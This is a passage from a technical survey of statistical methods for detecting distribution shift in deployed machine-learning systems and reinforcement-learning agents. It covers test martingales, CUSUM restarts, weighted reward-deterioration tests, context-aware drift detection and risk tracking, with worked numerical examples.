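- Online kernel CUSUM does something similar for recent windows of many different lengths and takes the largest result.
- NEWMA keeps two moving averages of the features, one of which gives more weight to recent inputs, and raises an alarm when they move apart.
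- Online RFF-MMD uses random Fourier features to compare the inputs before and after a set of possible starting times, spaced more and more widely into the past.

The first two need reference data known to be unshifted. NEWMA stores no past inputs, but both of its averages follow a slow drift, so it can miss the drift for the same reason a rolling reference can. *Optimal Online Change Detection via Random Fourier Features* (2025) introduced Online RFF-MMD and emphasizes that it needs neither a window length nor data certified as normal. The computation it needs grows only with the logarithm of the number of inputs, and its detection delay is within logarithmic factors of the best possible.

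Jiang and Bodenham's own detector adjusts how quickly old inputs lose their influence. It keeps a weighted average of past features, and before adding a new input it multiplies the old weights by a forgetting factor λ between 0 and 1. With λ = 0.99, an input's weight halves after about 69 steps. If new inputs differ from the average, the method lowers λ so the average catches up faster. When the stream settles, λ returns to nearly 1. In a simulation with a change after 1,000 observations, λ dropped soon after the change and then recovered. The detector ran about as fast as NEWMA and faster than the other methods they tried.

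The alarm depends only on the squared length of the average feature vector, so it can miss some shifts. Under a Gaussian kernel, if every input moves by the same amount, this length dips while the average blends old and new inputs, then returns to its earlier value. The alarm has to come during the dip. Jiang and Bodenham proved a limit on the chance of a false alarm for forgetting factors fixed in advance, but their method chooses them from the data, which weakens the guarantee. They acknowledge that finding the threshold for a desired average run length is not straightforward.

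### Test martingales

Test martingales limit false alarms without simulation or any knowledge of the distributions. The score is like the money of a gambler who starts with 1 unit and bets, input by input, that the stream has shifted. If nothing has shifted, the odds are fair, so the expected amount after the next bet equals the current amount, whatever has happened so far. A running score with this property is called a martingale. A large score is evidence of a shift, because the gambler would be unlikely to win that much at fair odds.

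Doob's inequality makes this precise. For a score that starts at 1 and never becomes negative,

P(the score ever reaches C) ≤ 1/C.

To see why, suppose the gambler stops on reaching C. Stopping early cannot make a fair game profitable, so the expected final amount is at most 1. The expected final amount is also at least C times the chance of reaching C, so that chance is at most 1/C. With an alarm threshold of 100, the chance of ever raising a false alarm is at most 1%, even if the operator checks the score after every input for years.

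Vovk, Petej and colleagues (2021), in *Retrain or not retrain*, build such scores with conformal prediction. They give each input a number, such as its distance from the nearest training example, and compute a p-value from its rank among all the inputs so far. If the inputs are exchangeable, these p-values are independent and uniformly distributed between 0 and 1. The gambler bets that they are not, for example by multiplying the score by 1 + (p − ½), so the score grows if large p-values are too common.

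One test of the method used chemical measurements of wines, switching from white to red after 1,000 wines. A martingale based on the distance to the nearest training example, with a threshold of 100, typically raised an alarm after 29 red wines. Scores based on a model's errors in predicting wine quality typically took 55 to 720 wines. The choice of score to rank therefore matters as much here as the choice of representation does in a single test.

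### Recency prediction

Luo and colleagues replaced the ranking with a guessing game. Their detector pairs each new input with a randomly chosen old one, and a neural network guesses which of the two is newer. If the inputs are exchangeable, the network can only be right half the time. The score after n guesses, of which S were right, is

Mₙ = e^S / ((1 + e)/2)ⁿ.

A correct guess multiplies the score by 1.46 and a wrong one by 0.54. The average of these factors is 1, so the game is fair. Since 1.46¹² is about 94, the fastest way for the score to reach a threshold of 100 is 13 correct guesses in a row from the start.

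After each guess, the detector adds the new input to the network's training data, so the network can learn what a new kind of shift looks like. The detector draws the old inputs used for guessing from a separate pool that the network does not train on. Strictly, the guarantee requires each guess to be a fair coin toss given all the earlier ones. If the detector reuses the same old inputs, a chance quirk in the pool can affect many guesses, so a large pool is safer.

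The size of the bet also limits what the detector can find. If the network is right with probability a, the logarithm of the score changes by a − 0.62 per guess on average. A network that is right 60% of the time has found a real difference, but the score still tends to shrink. At 90% accuracy, the score takes about 16 guesses to reach 100.

Luo and colleagues tested the method in 2022 on a simulated aircraft that steers along a runway by camera. Each taxiing run produced about 30 images, but the detector received only one of them, because images from the same run are too similar to count as independent evidence. The reference data came from 639 runs between 8 am and 5 pm. The detector then received images from runs from 5 pm onwards, in order, as it gradually got dark. They compared the detector with two conformal martingales based on the distance to the nearest earlier image, one using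 raw pixels and the other using features from a pretrained network. All three had an alarm threshold of 100.

| | Recency prediction | Conformal, pixels | Conformal, features |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean episodes until the alarm | 14.45 | 161.18 | 37.44 |
| Shifts missed in 100 trials | 0 | 34 | 1 |
| False alarms in 300 unshifted runs of 200 episodes | 2 | 2 | 1 |

Recency prediction raised its alarm at 5:12 pm on average, while the aircraft consistently failed to stay on the runway after about 6:20 pm. The conformal martingale on features raised its alarm at 5:30 pm, and the one on pixels only at 7:25 pm. The simulation packed 361 runs into five hours, so these times would be later at a quieter airport. In a separate experiment on detecting whether the camera had been knocked askew, recency prediction detected the change in all 100 trials, after 21.8 episodes on average. There were two false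 alarms in 300 runs, which is consistent with the guaranteed limit of 1%.

Recency prediction was eleven times as fast as the first conformal martingale mostly because that martingale used raw pixels. With good features, the advantage falls to a factor of 2.6. On distorted CIFAR-10 photographs, recency prediction was the fastest of the three methods for nine of the 15 kinds of distortion. For compressed images, it took 316 steps on average to detect the shift, compared with 36 for the conformal martingale on features.

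### The cost of never restarting

In the aircraft simulation, the shift began as soon as monitoring did. A real system may run normally for months before a shift, and during that time a test martingale usually shrinks. One correct and one wrong guess together multiply the recency score by 1.46 × 0.54 = 0.79. After 200 episodes without a shift, with half the guesses correct, the score is about 4 × 10⁻¹¹. Reaching 100 then takes 76 correct guesses in a row, instead of 13 from the starting score of 1.

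The expected score still stays at 1, even though the score falls in nearly all runs, because the average includes extremely rare runs in which it becomes enormous. In simulations by Vovk and colleagues, the median score of a conformal martingale after a million steps without a shift was 10⁻¹⁷²⁰.

Bhattacharyya and Ramdas (2026) proved in *Optimal distribution-free sequential change detection with conformal martingales* that the detection delay of such a martingale can grow in proportion to the length of the period before the shift. In one of their examples, if that period is long enough and no false alarm occurs during it, the delay is almost certain to exceed 9% of its length. CUSUM's delay does not depend on how long that period is.

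### Restarting and the guarantee it gives up

To fix this, the detector treats every moment as a possible start of the shift. The CUSUM version of a martingale M raises an alarm when the ratio Mₙ/Mᵢ reaches a threshold c for any earlier time i. In practice, the detector resets its score to 1 before a bet if the score has fallen below 1. Thirteen correct guesses in a row are then always enough to bring the score to 100, however long the system has been running.

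The Shiryaev-Roberts procedure adds up these ratios instead of taking the largest, as CUSUM does. Suppose a new gambler arrives with 1 unit before each input, while all the earlier gamblers keep betting. After n inputs they have brought n units in total, and since the game is fair when nothing has shifted, their expected combined wealth is also n. The procedure raises an alarm when this wealth reaches c. The expected number of units brought in by then equals the expected wealth, which is at least c. Each input brings in one unit, so the average run length is also at least c. CUSUM with the same threshold has the same guarantee, because the largest ratio never exceeds the sum and so CUSUM cannot raise an alarm earlier.

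Restarting gives up the limit on the probability of ever raising a false alarm. If the average run length is finite, a false alarm will happen sooner or later. A threshold of 100 guarantees only that the first false alarm will come after at least 100 inputs on average, so a restarted detector needs a much higher threshold. Vovk, Nouretdinov and Gammerman (2024), in *Validity and efficiency of the conformal CUSUM procedure*, show that if monitoring resumes after each alarm, a threshold of c limits the fraction of inputs that trigger false alarms to at most 1/c in the long run. They note that this limit is very conservative for CUSUM, so operators can often justify a lower threshold by simulation.

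Run lengths can also vary widely around their average. Vovk and colleagues simulated a Shiryaev-Roberts detector with c set to one million and no shift. The mean time to a false alarm was 1.125 million steps, but a quarter of the runs had one within 320,000 steps.

Bhattacharyya and Ramdas found a way to restart without giving up the stronger guarantee. The gambler who arrives before input k starts with wₖ units, and these amounts add up to at most 1 over the whole stream, so the chance that the gamblers' combined wealth ever reaches 100 is still at most 1%. Later gamblers start with less money and need more evidence, but if the amounts shrink slowly enough, the extra evidence grows only with the logarithm of k.

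The next table applies these schemes to recency prediction. It shows how many correct guesses in a row trigger an alarm after an uneventful period in which half the guesses were correct. The restarted scores may need fewer if they happen to be high when the shift begins.

| Uneventful episodes | Never restarted, threshold 100 | Shrinking stakes, threshold 100 | CUSUM, threshold 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
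| 0 | 13 | 16 | 25 |
| 200 | 76 | 35 | 25 |
| 10,000 | about 3,200 | 49 | 25 |
| Guarantee | at most a 1% chance of ever raising a false alarm | the same | average run length of at least 10,000 |

The calculation uses the stakes that Bhattacharyya and Ramdas recommend and, for simplicity, the richest gambler's wealth instead of the total. A score that never restarts is best for a short deployment, but CUSUM does better after about 40 uneventful episodes.

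Bhattacharyya and Ramdas also let the detector learn from recent p-values which way to bet. They proved that, for independent inputs and a late enough shift, the version with a guaranteed run length achieves the classical delay of ln γ / D without knowing either distribution. The full method requires a lot of computation because it updates about t²/2 scores at step t, or 50 million for the 10,000th input. Their simulations used a simpler version that bets in a fixed way. With shrinking stakes, this version was up to about 350 times faster than a martingale that never restarts.

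Conformal martingales also have a problem that restarting does not solve, which Vovk and colleagues call "decay". Each p-value ranks an input against all earlier ones, including those that arrived after the shift. As these accumulate, inputs from the new distribution stop looking unusual and the score stops growing, much as a rolling reference absorbs a change. Bhattacharyya and Ramdas proved that if the shift comes at a fixed early time, no method that limits the chance of ever raising a false alarm is guaranteed to detect every possible shift, however long it runs. Running longer adds inputs only from the new distribution. Recency prediction is less prone to decay because it compares new inputs with a fixed pool of old ones.

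An operator who plans to replace or retrain the system on a known date needs a guarantee against false alarms only until then. Vovk and colleagues suggest simulating the restarted score over the planned lifetime and choosing a threshold that it rarely reaches when nothing has shifted. For a lifetime of one million inputs, they ran 100,000 simulations and chose a threshold of 400,000, which keeps the chance of a false alarm from one CUSUM score below 1%. They combine this with an ordinary martingale with a threshold of 100, so the detector can also respond quickly to a shift early in the deployment.

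## When the data come from an agent that acts

Most of the calculations above treat inputs as independent draws. An agent repeatedly observes its surroundings and chooses an action, using a rule called its policy. Its observations are not independent, because each one tends to resemble those just before it and because the agent's actions affect what it observes next.

### Correlation between steps

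A robot crossing a warehouse records almost the same scene in consecutive camera frames. The simplest model of such data is a first-order autoregressive series, in which each value is a fraction ρ of the previous one plus independent noise. Values k steps apart then have correlation ρᵏ.

The effective sample size is the number of independent observations that would estimate the mean equally well. For a long series of n steps, it is about

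n · (1 − ρ) / (1 + ρ).

With ρ = 0.9, the mean of 1,000 steps is about as precise as the mean of 53 independent ones, and its standard deviation is 4.4 times what the formula for independent data gives. An operator who ignores this and compares the mean of 1,000 steps with its known long-run value, using a two-sided test at the 5% level, will get a false alarm about 65% of the time. A permutation test that shuffles single steps fails for the same reason as one that shuffles single parcels from uniform pallets.

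Replacing n with the effective sample size fixes the problem only if the correlation follows a simple pattern. Greenberg and Mannor (2021), in *Detecting Rewards Deterioration in Episodic Reinforcement Learning*, measured the pattern for HalfCheetah, a simulated two-dimensional runner. Rewards, which score the agent's performance at each step, were correlated with rewards hundreds of steps later. The correlation between two rewards depended on their position in the run as well as the distance between them, and the variance kept changing until the end of the run.

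### Shifts caused by the agent's own choices

Suppose the parcel robot picks from two conveyor belts. On belt A, 5% of parcels are fragile, and on belt B, 30% are. The robot takes 80% of its parcels from belt A, so 0.8 × 5% + 0.2 × 30% = 10% of the parcels it handles are fragile. After a software update it takes only 40% from belt A, and the fragile share rises to 20%. A test on a window of 100 parcels now has an 87% chance of raising an alarm, although neither belt has changed.

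The alarm is correct in that the robot's inputs have shifted, but an operator who looks for a new supplier to explain the shift will not find one. An agent that is still learning keeps changing its policy, so its inputs may never settle into a stable distribution.

### Whole episodes as observations

Many agents perform the same task repeatedly. An episode is one complete run of the task, such as one delivery. If the policy is fixed, nothing carries over between runs, and the starting conditions are drawn independently, then the episodes are independent of each other, however complicated the dependence within each one. The operator can then apply an ordinary two-sample test, treating each episode as one data point.

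These conditions can fail, for example when consecutive deliveries share the same weather or the robot retains memory of the previous delivery. The operator then needs longer blocks, such as whole days.

The main drawback of using whole episodes is slow detection. In an earlier example, a KS test on 32 numbers needed a window of about 360 inputs to detect a shift that affected a tenth of them. If each input is an episode of 1,000 steps, that is 360,000 steps. The test also cannot respond until an episode ends. Recency prediction has this limit too, and Luo and colleagues say it is not meant to trigger an intervention within an episode. Reducing an episode to one number, such as its total reward, also hides when in the episode the rewards changed.

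### A weighted test for falling rewards

Greenberg and Mannor designed a test that treats episodes as independent but uses the reward at each step within them. It applies to a trained agent that no longer changes. The operator first records the agent's rewards over many reference episodes of T steps each, then estimates the mean reward at each step, μ, and the covariance matrix Σ, which holds the variance of each step's reward and the covariance between the rewards at every pair of steps.

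The test looks for a uniform deterioration, in which the mean reward falls by the same amount ε at every step and Σ stays the same. Write x for the list of rewards in an episode and **1** for a list of T ones. The test gives the steps the weights

w = Σ⁻¹**1**,

and raises an alarm if the weighted sum wᵀx is too low. If the steps are uncorrelated, each weight is 1 divided by the step's variance, so noisy steps count for less.

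The weights come from the likelihood ratio. If rewards are jointly normal, with density f₀ before the deterioration and f₁ after it, then

ln( f₁(x) / f₀(x) ) = −ε · wᵀ(x − μ) − ½ε² · wᵀ**1**.

The test depends on the data only through wᵀx, and a lower value is always stronger evidence of deterioration. By the Neyman-Pearson lemma, no other test with the same false-alarm rate has more power. The weights don't depend on ε, so the operator doesn't need to know it.

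Take an episode with two uncorrelated steps, whose rewards have variances 1 and 100, and suppose that both means fall by 1:

| | Plain sum | Weighted sum |
|---|---|---|
| Weights | 1 and 1 | 1 and 0.01 |
| Fall in the sum | 2 | 1.01 |
| Standard deviation of the sum | 10.05 | 1.005 |
| Fall divided by standard deviation | 0.20 | 1.00 |
| Episodes needed for 95% power at α = 5% | about 270 | 11 |

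Weighting makes the signal about five times stronger relative to the noise. In general, the square of this gain is

G² = (**1**ᵀΣ⁻¹**1**)(**1**ᵀΣ**1**) / T²,

which is 1.01 × 101 / 4 = 25.5 in the example. This is also the factor by which weighting reduces the number of episodes needed. An operator who used only the first step would do almost as well as with the weighted sum, and five times better than with the plain sum. So adding data to an unweighted test can make it worse.

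When steps are correlated, some weights can be negative. If two steps have variances of 1 and 4 and a correlation of 0.9, their weights are 2.9 and −1.1. The second step then mainly cancels noise it shares with the first.

Correlation alone need not produce a gain, however. For the autoregressive series with ρ = 0.9, nearly all the weights are equal, and weighting raises the effective sample size of 1,000 steps only from 53.1 to 53.6. (Greenberg and Mannor state that G² exceeds 1 whenever the eigenvalues of Σ, which are the variances of its principal components, differ. Two steps with equal variances and a correlation of 0.5 are a counterexample: the eigenvalues are 1.5 and 0.5, but the weights are equal and G² is 1.)

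If the rewards are not normally distributed, the test may no longer be the best possible. But Greenberg and Mannor proved that, with enough episodes, it is still at least as powerful as a test on the plain mean for detecting a small uniform fall in rewards. The test also works partway through an episode, using the part of Σ that covers the steps so far.

A second version allows for deterioration in only some of the steps. It computes Σ⁻¹(x − μ), which gives one number per step, and sums the lowest 90% of them, or another percentage the operator chooses.

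### Setting the threshold by resampling episodes

The operator wants to run the test many times per episode, perhaps on both a short and a long stretch of recent data. In HalfCheetah, Greenberg and Mannor tested two stretches 40 times per episode, or 4,000 tests in 50 episodes. A Bonferroni correction would require a p-value below 0.00125%, which is far too strict for tests that share so much data.

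They instead set the threshold with a bootstrap, a method that simulates new data by drawing from recorded data with replacement:

1. Draw whole episodes at random from the reference set and join them into an artificial stream.
2. Run every test on this stream exactly as in deployment, and record the lowest p-value.
3. Repeat this many times.
4. Set the alarm threshold at the value that the lowest p-value falls below in 5% of the artificial streams.

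Drawing whole episodes preserves the correlations within them, and running the full schedule of tests accounts for the overlap between tests. If nothing shifts, the false-alarm rate is then about 5% per 50 episodes, or roughly one per 1,000 episodes. The individual p-values also come from resampling, so they need enough repetitions. If 5% of the artificial streams reach the lowest p-value that the repetitions allow, no real stream can fall below the threshold.

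### Results in three simulated tasks

Greenberg and Mannor tried the method on three standard simulations. In Pendulum the agent has to keep a pole upright, in HalfCheetah it has to run as fast as possible, and in Humanoid it has to walk without falling. They recorded 3,000 to 10,000 reference episodes for each task and then changed the simulation without retraining the agent. The changes included heavier bodies, stronger gravity, noisy actions and a higher control cost, which is subtracted from the reward when the agent uses force. They ran each test 100 times per change, for up to 30 episodes in Pendulum and Humanoid and up to 50 in HalfCheetah.

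The false alarm rate stayed close to 5% per 30 or 50 episodes. The covariance-based tests detected increased control costs in every run, usually within a few episodes. A test on the plain mean did not detect even a tripling of control cost in Pendulum. CUSUM and Hotelling's test, a standard test for a change in several means at once, also did very poorly at detecting increased control costs.

The variances of Pendulum's steps differ by up to five orders of magnitude, which makes the size of the gap less surprising. If half the steps had variance 1, half had variance 100,000 and all were uncorrelated, G² would be about 25,000. In HalfCheetah, the later steps are noisier, and the three standard tests sometimes did better with the first 100 steps of an episode than with ten full episodes, as in the two-step example.

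An increase in control cost is a favourable case for the method because it lowers the reward directly without changing how the agent moves, so the deterioration is likely to be fairly uniform. A longer pole in Pendulum was much harder to detect, and both versions of the test did badly, because some rewards fell while those with the largest weights rose slightly. With a shorter pole, the test raised alarms about the heavily weighted steps even when the average reward had gone up. Greenberg and Mannor regard this as useful early warning, but an operator who cares only about total reward would call it a false alarm.

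Their remedy is to run the second version of the test alongside the plain mean and Hotelling's test, using the bootstrap to set a joint threshold. This combination never performed much worse than the best of the three. It also needs less reference data than the main experiments used. In HalfCheetah, 300 reference episodes were enough to control false alarms in single tests, and power was similar to that with 10,000 episodes.

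The method works for any signal recorded at each step, including the representation of an input, but the number of covariances grows quickly. With 32 numbers at each of 40 points in an episode, Σ contains about 820,000 distinct entries, and 300 episodes would be too few to estimate them without simplifying assumptions.

### Monitoring more than the reward

Reward monitoring detects a shift only if the shift affects the reward. Luo and colleagues give the example of a bolt that loosens slowly without affecting performance and then falls out. A monitor of task success would not detect the loosening before the bolt fell out.

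*The Informational Cost of Agency* (2026) compares reward monitoring with measures of how closely an agent's actions and observations are coupled. Over 168 trials in which the researchers disturbed the agent or its environment, reward monitoring detected 44% of the disturbances and the coupling measures detected 89%. The coupling measures had an advantage, because there were four of them and an alarm from any one counted as a detection. The reward monitor also used plain averages, without the weighting that made such a difference in Pendulum.

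In later benchmarks, results depend heavily on the type of shift. *OOD-RL-Bench* (2026) includes a gradual drift in which the simulated mechanics change over 200 steps, as if a joint were stiffening. The first steps look almost normal, so detectors that look for single outliers miss the onset, while CUSUM can accumulate the evidence. It also includes a sudden jump in the observations, which distance-based detectors catch almost perfectly. However, the jump scenario alters recorded observations without letting the agent react to them, so it omits the feedback between actions and inputs.

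Detection is even harder when the agent's policy keeps changing. *Online Change-point Detection for Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) applies a sliding-window KS test to a smoothed signal from several agents that are learning together. When the researchers changed the reward function, the KS test detected the change earlier than a rival method, but it also raised hundreds of alarms before and after the change. Both problems described above may have contributed, since smoothing makes neighbouring values more correlated and the agents' behaviour was already changing as they learned.

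### Allowing for expected changes of context

If an operator knows why the inputs vary, the test can account for this. Cobb and Van Looveren (2022), in *Context-Aware Drift Detection*, attach a context to each input, such as the time of day. Their null hypothesis is that inputs *with the same context* have the same distribution in the reference sample and the window. In their example, a camera recording only wolves and owls at night is no cause for alarm, but an owl in the daytime is.

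With only two contexts, the operator could compare night images with night images. When the context is continuous or has several components, exact matches are rare, so Cobb and Van Looveren use a weighted form of MMD. They set aside some of the contexts in the window, say a quarter. For each one, they compute an MMD that counts a pair of inputs only if both have contexts similar to that one. They then average the results.

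The permutation step also has to change. Suppose the reference sample contains 500 day and 500 night images, and the window contains 100 night images. An ordinary shuffle would put day images in the artificial windows, although the real window has none. Cobb and Van Looveren instead estimate the probability that an input with a given context belongs to the window, which here is 100/600, or one in six, for night images and zero for day images. Each reshuffle then assigns each night image to the window with that probability and leaves all the day images in the reference sample. The method cannot handle a context that occurs only in the window, such as the first fog of the year, because the reference sample has nothing to compare it with.

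In simulations, ordinary two-sample tests raised far too many false alarms when the range of contexts narrowed even slightly, while the context-aware test kept its false-alarm rate at the intended level. The context-aware test also had more power than an ordinary test run on a matched subset of the reference sample. Another experiment used photographs from six broad classes, with the classifier's own prediction as the context. The context-aware test had more power than ordinary MMD when the contents of one or two classes changed, and about the same power when three or more changed.

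For the robot with two belts, the context would be the belt. The share of fragile items is still 5% on belt A and 30% on belt B, so the test would not raise an alarm about the software update. The belt is therefore a good choice of context if the operator only wants to detect changes in the warehouse, but not if the operator also wants to know when the robot starts to behave differently.

### When actions depend on earlier observations

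The context-aware test still assumes that inputs are independent once their contexts are known, an assumption that an agent can also violate. For example, if the robot leaves a belt whenever it encounters a fragile parcel, the last parcel before each switch is always fragile.

Nair and Janson (2023), in *Randomization Tests for Adaptively Collected Data*, solve this for an agent whose policy is known. They test whether the outcome of a given action in a given context changes over time. The test works like a permutation test, except that each ordering of the data counts towards the p-value in proportion to the probability that the policy would have chosen those actions in that order.

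Suppose the robot picks its first belt at random. After a sturdy parcel it stays on the same belt with probability 0.9, and after a fragile one it switches with probability 0.9. It takes two sturdy parcels and then a fragile one from belt A, followed by a sturdy one from belt B. The probability of these choices is 0.5 × 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.3645. If the fragile parcel had come first, the same choices of belt would have had probability 0.5 × 0.1 × 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.0045. An ordinary permutation test would weight the two orderings equally, but the second should have 1/81 of the weight of the first.

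Weighting the orderings this way keeps the false-alarm rate within its limit at any sample size. The test has good power only if many orderings have similar weights. Nair and Janson developed ways to find such orderings for several common kinds of policy. The operator also needs the policy's exact probability for every action it could have taken, which may not be available for a purchased system.

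### Testing whether the best action has changed

Other tests focus on whether a change matters for the agent's decisions. In *Testing Stationarity and Change Point Detection in Reinforcement Learning*, Li, Shi and colleagues (2022) test whether the optimal Q-function stays constant over time. This function gives the total reward an agent can expect if it takes a given action in a given situation and then acts as well as possible, with later rewards counting for less. The mix of situations and the policy that collected the data may both change without violating the null hypothesis.

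For each possible change time, the method estimates the Q-function separately from the data before and after it. It averages the difference between the two estimates over the recorded situations and actions, gives less weight to times near either end, and takes the largest result. A bootstrap sets the threshold. In simulations with 25 or 100 recorded sequences of 100 steps, the test controlled false alarms, but gradual changes were harder to detect than sudden ones.

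Li and colleagues also applied the method to data from a study in which medical interns received activity prompts on their phones. People may get used to such prompts and stop responding. Using only the data collected after the latest detected change to choose a policy gave an estimated gain of about 100 steps a day per person in some medical specialties.

This test is "model-free" because it does not estimate how the environment works. *A Robust Test for the Stationarity Assumption in Sequential Decision Making* (Wang, Shi and Wu, 2023) presents a model-based test. *Statistical Inference in Reinforcement Learning* (2025), a survey, reports that both kinds of test can locate changes accurately and so improve the policies that agents learn afterwards. They are therefore better suited to choosing retraining data than to stopping an agent quickly.

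### Changes that the agent's routine never reveals

A change in the environment can also have no effect on the agent's data. If a robot's current task never uses one of its joints, that joint could lose most of its strength without affecting any observation. Nguyen and Huynh (2026), in *Diagnose, Recover, Certify*, point out that the data then have the same distribution as before, so passive monitoring provides no information about the change. The weakness appears only when a later task needs the joint.

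The operator therefore has to make the agent do something different. Nguyen and Huynh use short test movements, each aimed at one part. They predict the response for a healthy part and for a part with a known fault, then measure how far the actual response has moved from the first prediction towards the second. After the tests, the agent takes on a new task only if a cautious estimate of its performance is high enough, and otherwise switches to a fallback policy. The method assumes that at most one part has failed.

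*DARLING* (2026) proposes probing for agents that continue to learn. In some episodes the agent chooses its actions at random, and a separate change detector monitors the outcomes of each action in each state at each step. When any detector raises an alarm, the agent starts learning from scratch. A small problem with 10 states, 4 actions and 20 steps per episode needs 800 streams of rewards and 8,000 streams of transitions between states, so each detector must have a very low false-alarm rate. Random actions can also be harmful, for instance when a robot is holding glassware.

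## Telling harmful shifts from harmless ones

A two-sample test on the inputs can show that their distribution has changed, but the operator usually wants to know whether the system is making more mistakes. A shift is harmful if it raises the system's error rate, or another measure of cost, by more than a tolerance the operator has chosen. Shifts and harm can occur together or separately, as the parcel robot illustrates:

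| | Performance gets worse | Performance stays the same |
|---|---|---|
| The inputs shift | Dust builds up on the camera. The images get blurrier, and the robot misreads more marks. | A supplier switches to grey wrapping. The images change, but the robot reads the marks as well as before. |
| The inputs do not shift | A supplier packs glassware in cartons that used to hold towels. The images look the same, but the robot grips the glass too hard. | On an ordinary day, 12 parcels in a window of 100 carry the mark instead of the usual 10. |

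A test on the inputs should raise an alarm for the dust and the grey wrapping, while a test for harm should raise one for the dust and the glassware. Any alarm on the ordinary day is a false alarm.

### Shifts that do no harm

Rabanser and colleagues found two harmless shifts in standard image collections, neither of which made the classifier perform worse. One was between MNIST's original training and test images, whose sixes have slightly different shapes. The other was in COIL-100, which contains photographs of 100 objects from all sides. When the researchers shuffled these photographs and split them at random, their tests found no shift. When they put angles from 0° to 175° in the reference sample and angles from 180° to 355° in the window, the tests detected one.

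Whether a shift is harmful can depend on the task. Podkopaev and Ramdas (2022), in *Tracking the risk of a deployed model and detecting harmful distribution shifts*, give an example in which the inputs are points in a plane. The two classes form round clouds with standard deviation 1 and centres 4 apart. The share of the first class falls from 70% to 30%. This raises the error rate of the classifier that was best for the old mix only from 2.1% to 3.0%, because the clouds hardly overlap. If the centres were 2 apart, the same change would raise it from 13.9% to 22.1%. A test on the inputs could detect the change in both cases, but its p-value would not show which one was harmful.

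Rabanser and colleagues check for harm by labelling a few well-chosen inputs:

1. Train a second classifier to distinguish reference inputs from recent ones.
2. Pick the recent inputs that it most confidently assigns to the window.
3. Obtain the right answers for these inputs.
4. Compare them with the deployed model's answers, and treat the shift as harmful if accuracy is below a chosen limit.

The researchers classed the MNIST split as harmless based on this check. When they rotated, moved and zoomed MNIST digits by medium amounts, accuracy on the labelled images was well below normal, so they classed that shift as harmful.

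They report that a good estimate of accuracy needed 100 to 1,000 times fewer labels than there were images in the sample, or 10 to 100 labels for 10,000 images. If the true accuracy is 95%, the estimate's standard error is 2.2 percentage points with 100 labels and 6.9 points with 10, so the check can only reveal large drops in accuracy.

The labelled inputs are also not typical of the window. If a shift affects a tenth of the images and the model gets half of those wrong, the check may find an accuracy near 50%, although overall accuracy has fallen by less than 5 points. The check is useful for finding a severe problem in a small part of the stream, but it does not measure the system's error rate. It also cannot find the glassware in the towel cartons, because the second classifier cannot distinguish those cartons from the images.

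### Harm without a visible shift

The glassware is an example of pure concept shift, which no test on the inputs can detect. *Task-Driven Detection of Distribution Shifts with Statistical Guarantees for Robot Learning* (Farid, Veer and colleagues, 2021) describes a physical example with a drone. The drone's policy receives a depth image, which records the distance to surrounding objects, and picks one of several pre-recorded manoeuvres. Wind from a fan pushed the drone off course, but the wind did not appear in the depth image and so did not affect the policy's output.

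A system can also fail on rare inputs that were always part of its normal work. Pal, Bhattacharya and Singh (2026), in *Blind-Spot Mass*, propose a way to measure how common such inputs are. They divide the possible inputs into states, such as kinds of product, and count how often each state occurs in n training examples. The blind-spot mass is the total probability of all states with fewer than τ examples:

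B(τ) = Σ P(x), summed over the states x that occur fewer than τ times.

For τ = 1, this is the chance that the next input belongs to a state with no training examples. The Good-Turing estimate of this chance is f₁/n, where f₁ is the number of states that occur exactly once in the n training examples. This is because if we remove one training example at random and treat it as the next input, the chance that its state occurs nowhere else in the data is f₁/n. If 200 products each appear once among 10,000 training parcels, about 2% of future parcels will be products the robot has never seen.

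Pal and colleagues calculated the blind-spot mass for two very different datasets with τ = 5. One came from wrist-worn motion sensors, and the other from 275 hospital admissions, with the first four digits of the main diagnosis code as the state. The result was about 95% for both. For the hospital data, this means 261 of the 275 admissions had a main diagnosis that occurred fewer than five times.

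These figures depend heavily on how finely the researchers divided the states. In a public dataset of physical activities, they started with 14 states, one per activity. Adding the sensor's tilt and the intensity of movement raised the number to 78 and increased the blind-spot mass. They used a still finer division to get 95% for the wrist sensors. With fine enough states, almost every input is unique and the blind-spot mass approaches 100%, so the agreement between the two datasets is not evidence of a general law. The model may also be right on a state with few examples, since that state may resemble a common one.

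Still, rare states can cause harm that shift detection will never reveal. Suppose the robot always drops one type of parcel, which makes up 0.5% of parcels in both deployment and the reference sample. A two-sample test will correctly find no shift. The robot's measured accuracy of, say, 98% is also correct, because a random test set contains these parcels in the usual proportion. But a small test set may contain too few of them to reveal the pattern, which matters if they are the most expensive parcels. Pal and colleagues recommend measuring blind-spot mass before deployment and using shift tests afterwards.

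### Tracking the error rate with labels

If the right answers become available, even with a delay, the operator can test for harm directly. Podkopaev and Ramdas track the risk, which is the average loss per input. If the loss is 1 for a wrong answer and 0 for a right one, the risk is the error rate. Any other loss will do if it has a fixed upper and lower limit. The method works as follows:

1. From labelled reference inputs, compute an upper confidence bound U on the reference risk. The chance that the true risk exceeds U is at most δ_S.
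2. After each labelled input in deployment, compute a lower confidence bound Lₜ on the average risk so far. The chance that *any* of these bounds is ever above the true value is at most δ_T.
3. Raise an alarm when Lₜ > U + ε, where ε is the tolerated increase in risk.

The bounds in step 2 are called a confidence sequence. Ordinary confidence bounds would not work because of the optional stopping problem. One way to build a confidence sequence is to run a test martingale against every possible error rate and rule out each rate whose score reaches 1/δ_T. Lₜ is then the lowest rate not yet ruled out.

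The guarantee follows from a chain of inequalities. If both bounds hold and the risk has stayed within the tolerance, then

Lₜ ≤ current average risk ≤ reference risk + ε ≤ U + ε,

and there is no alarm. A false alarm requires one of the bounds to fail, so the chance of ever raising one is at most δ_S + δ_T. The proof makes no assumption about the type of shift, so the method can detect concept shift as well.

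Suppose staff check 1,000 reference parcels and find that the robot mishandled 20. With δ_S = 2.5%, an exact binomial calculation gives U = 3.1%. If the operator tolerates an increase of 5 percentage points, Lₜ has to exceed 8.1% to raise an alarm. With δ_T also 2.5% and ideally chosen bets, the number of checked parcels this takes is about

ln(1/δ_T) / D,

where D is the Kullback-Leibler divergence between the new error rate and 8.1%. If the error rate rises to 20%, this is about 50 parcels. If it rises to 10%, it is about 1,600, even though the robot is making five times as many mistakes as before.

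The choice of bounds also affects how quickly the test detects a harmful shift, and whether it detects it at all. Hoeffding's inequality, a standard formula that ignores how much the losses vary, would give U = 6.3% for the same 1,000 parcels, putting the alarm line at 11.3%. Detecting an error rate of 20% would then take about 120 parcels, and the test would be very unlikely to detect a rate of 10%. In simulations, Podkopaev and Ramdas also found that bounds that adapt to the variance gave more power and earlier alarms.

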